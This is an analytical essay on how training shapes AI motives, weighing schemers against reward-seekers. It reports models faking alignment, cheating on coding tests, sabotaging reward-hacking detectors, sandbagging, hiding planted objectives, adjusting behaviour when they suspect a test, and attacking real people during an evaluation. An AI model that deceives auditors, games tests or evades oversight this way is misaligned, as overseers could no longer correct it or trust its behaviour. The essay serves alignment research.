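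A patchwork of drives is more likely when training is less varied. If developers use only a few kinds of reward, one drive for each may be enough. But a patchwork may contain no drive suited to a new kind of task, while an agent that wants reward and knows how the task is scored can do well at once. Training also strengthens general motives in more situations, which is one of Redwood Research's reasons for taking both fitness-seekers and schemers seriously.

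### Counting the motives

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) discusses an argument based on counting the goals that could lead a model to behave well in training. Almost any long-term goal gives a model that understands its situation a reason to behave well, because otherwise training may change the goal. A model that behaves well for this reason is called a schemer. Far fewer goals lead to good behaviour directly, so if we know only that a model's goal led to high reward, it may seem likely that the model is a schemer.

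Carlsmith relies on a loose version of this argument, in which scheming deserves substantial weight because it could arise in many ways, unless we have some reason to think that training avoids them. He does not rely on the strict version, in which every goal is equally likely. After considering other arguments too, Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for goal-directed models that are capable of it and are trained with standard methods.

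Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would show neural networks can't generalise. Consider a network that must answer 20 yes-or-no questions and has learned the right answers to ten. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of answers to the rest, all of which fit its training. Only 11 have at least nine right answers. If all the sets were equally likely, the network would have about a 1 per cent chance of doing that well, but real networks often answer new questions correctly. Belrose and Pope conclude that we have no more reason to treat all goals as equally likely than to treat all sets of answers that way.

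Evan Hubinger, a co-author of the paper with the red doors, responded that they should have counted the programs or weight settings that produce a behaviour. A simple rule may leave many of a network's weights free to vary, whereas memorising arbitrary answers constrains more of them. Counting weight settings could therefore favour networks that generalise, and it might still favour schemers. This preserves the form of the argument, but its conclusion now depends on how many weight settings produce each motive, which nobody has measured for a large language model.

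### Why a count needs a measure

Counting possible motives gives a probability only if we also choose a probability measure, a rule that divides a total probability of 1 among them. Suppose that a model either seeks reward or schemes to achieve one of 1,000 long-term goals. If all 1,001 motives are equally likely, the probability of scheming is 99.9 per cent. If reward-seeking and scheming are equally likely, it is 50 per cent. We could raise the first figure by counting making steel paperclips and making brass paperclips as separate goals, although this would change nothing about how models learn. If the list of goals is infinite, they cannot all be equally likely, because equal positive probabilities would add up to more than 1 and probabilities of zero would add up to zero.

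We could instead use a simplicity prior, as Armstrong and Mindermann did for interpretations of people. If each distant end takes 12 bits more to describe than reward-seeking, its weight is 1/2¹², or 1/4,096, that of reward-seeking. The 1,000 ends together then have about a quarter of the weight of reward-seeking, and the probability of scheming is about 20 per cent. If each end takes only 8 more bits, the probability is about 80 per cent. Four bits is tiny compared with the size of a language model, and no one knows how to measure these descriptions that precisely. As with the 999! rankings that share a best setting, the number of possibilities matters much less than the weight we give to each.

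Simplicity doesn't clearly favour one kind of motive. A single goal that applies everywhere may be easier to encode than a large collection of drives. But a schemer also has to reason that good behaviour serves its goal, and this reasoning may never change what it does in training. Redwood Research suggests that the unused reasoning might gradually disappear, leaving an agent that simply wants to be selected. A collection of drives takes more to describe, but a habit that suits the situation can act faster than a long chain of reasoning.

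Reward training starts from a pretrained language model, which has already learned from human text how helpful assistants, cheats and loyal employees tend to behave. This may make it easy for training to reach the motive the developers want, even if that motive doesn't earn the most reward.

A toy calculation shows how selection can overcome this advantage. Suppose the intended motive starts with a 90 per cent share and reward-seeking with 10 per cent. Training multiplies each share by e^(k × reward), where k is the strength of selection, then rescales the shares to total 100 per cent. As in the coding example, the reward is 14 for the intended motive and 16 for reward-seeking. The intended motive's share falls to about 77 per cent if k is 0.5, and to about 2 per cent if k is 3.

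The calculation leaves out the path of training. An agent that gets caught using an obvious shortcut early on may stop trying shortcuts and never discover a subtler one that would have worked. Two models with the same reward function and starting weights can therefore end up with different motives because they tried different things during training. Motives may also change after training if the model reflects on its goals or shares a memory with other copies of itself. Redwood Research thinks it is hard to predict what motives such reflection would produce.

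### Changing one line of a training prompt

An experiment at Anthropic showed that the context of a rewarded behaviour can strongly affect what else a model learns. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained model extra documents about ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training runs, choosing tasks they knew a model could cheat on. One trick was to end the program early with the exit code that signals success, so that the tests appeared to pass.

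As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests. When the researchers asked about its goals, 50 per cent of its responses included reasoning about pretending to be aligned. When they used it as a coding agent on their own safety research, it tried in 12 per cent of runs to sabotage code for detecting reward hacking. Standard training on chat conversations made it behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it worked as an agent.

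The researchers then added one line to the training prompt that presented the cheating as acceptable, a technique they call inoculation prompting. The model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

The behavioural selection model offers an explanation. Without the extra line permitting cheating, an agent that wants to do what its developers intend submits the honest solution and loses reward. With the line, the same agent can cheat without going against their wishes, and so earn as much reward as any other. The line therefore adds a benign motive to those compatible with the rewarded behaviour, and pretraining may make that motive easy to reach. Without permission to cheat, the patterns that earn high reward are more likely to be ones that pretraining associated with dishonest characters.

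The two models' behaviour in training was not strictly identical, because one learned to cheat with permission and the other without it. This difference appears in the prompts but not in the submitted code, so an observer would need to see the prompts to get this clue to how each model might generalise. The experiment also did not identify either model's motive. The sabotage could have come from a general wish to avoid oversight or from a learned habit of acting like the kind of character who cheats, and these might lead to different behaviour in untested situations.

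### Audits for planted objectives

One way to test whether investigators can identify a model's objective is to give the model a known objective and see if they find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained a language model on synthetic documents that presented these biases as real. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases. It also exploited the other five, although it had never received a reward for doing so.

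This result is evidence against the simplest rival explanation, that the model had learned 47 separate habits. A general tendency to do whatever reward models rate highly, combined with what the model had read about them, explains why it also exploited the remaining five. The researchers also trained the model not to reveal this objective when asked.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had access to its weights and training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not discover it. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, provoking revealing behaviour, and using sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret.

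With only four teams, we can't say how much each kind of access helped. Access to the training data was especially useful in this case because the data included documents that described the biases. If an objective arose by accident, the training data might contain no description of it. The objective might also be a mix of several goals. A team that looked for a single goal could then find one that fitted most of the evidence and still be wrong about what the model would do next.

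Later audits had mixed results. In July 2025, Anthropic had AI agents investigate the same model. A single investigation found the planted objective 13 per cent of the time, and combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42 per cent. That December, the UK government's AI Security Institute published an auditing game that tested ten ways to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. The auditors could not reliably distinguish the sandbagging models from the others. Training the models on a correct demonstration consistently restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

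These success rates matter when an audit of an ordinary model finds nothing. Suppose we think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that audits never raise false alarms. If audits find hidden objectives 75 per cent of the time, a clean result lowers the probability to about 6 per cent. If they find them 13 per cent of the time, it falls only to about 18 per cent. We can measure the success rate only for planted objectives, because those are the only cases in which we know the right answer. The rate for natural objectives could be much lower or higher.

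### When the model suspects a test

An experimenter can tell motives apart by creating a situation in which they lead to different actions, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin in CoinRun. This worked because the game-playing networks could not tell that they were being tested. A language model may suspect that it is being tested, and if its motive is to gain influence after release, it then has a reason to behave as its developers would like.

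Language models now commonly suspect that they are being evaluated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that help overseers to catch misbehaviour are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the findings, reports that in 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

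If we trusted only the runs in which Mythos 5.2 did not raise the possibility that it was being tested, 1,000 runs would leave us with 40. If the model would do something harmful in 1 per cent of real cases, there is a 67 per cent chance that none of the 40 runs would show it. These runs might also be unrepresentative, and the model might have suspected a test without writing it down. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes this as a growing problem and reports that researchers who examined a Mythos model's internal activity found it recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour without any trace in its reasoning.

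However, a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. Anthropic looked for effects on behaviour by examining its models' internal activity during automated audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results. In 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the evidence connected awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other Claude models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The model might have behaved better because it suspected a test, or taken a risk because it thought nothing was real.

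A more direct method is to tell a model that it is being tested and measure how its behaviour changes. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a task that tempted models to take a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, with rates of 57 and 53 per cent. The result comes from one environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

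A model whose aim was to hide its cheating would respond to the extra line in this way, but so would a model whose aim was to do what the task's designers intended, if it inferred from the line that they cared about how it behaved as well as its score. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, provide some support for the second explanation. They studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Telling the agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects.

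All six models also did worse in the safety evaluations than in comparable real use at OpenAI. We would expect the reverse if they had been trying to look safe whenever they suspected a test. The gap was largest for the models that most often voiced a wrong idea of what the evaluation was testing, so confusion may explain much of it. These results are reassuring about those models in those tasks, but a model that hid its motives well might show no gap. Redwood Research points out that some reward-seekers might always act as though they were in training, however strong the evidence that they were not. Consistent behaviour would then be compatible with both reward-seeking and good intentions.

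A model's own explanation may not reveal its motive either. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. We would not expect this if the attacks were caused by a belief that the targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

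Good behaviour is just as hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. Training may have improved them, or they may have been more aware that they were being evaluated. To tell these explanations apart, investigators need observations that don't depend on fooling the model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring models during training and real use, in addition to fixed tests and adversarial audits.

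Honest tests don't require deceiving the model, but they work only if the model believes the offer. They also can't distinguish a model that wants influence from one with the intended motive, since both refuse. And if developers train a model until it passes, they may give it a motive that the test can't detect. In a hypothetical group of 100 models, 60 have the intended motive, 30 want reward and 10 want influence. An honest test exposes the 30 that want reward. If the developers discard those 30, 10 of the remaining 70 models, or 14 per cent, want influence. If the developers instead retrain them, and half acquire the intended motive while the other half learn to want influence, all 100 models pass and 25 per cent want influence.
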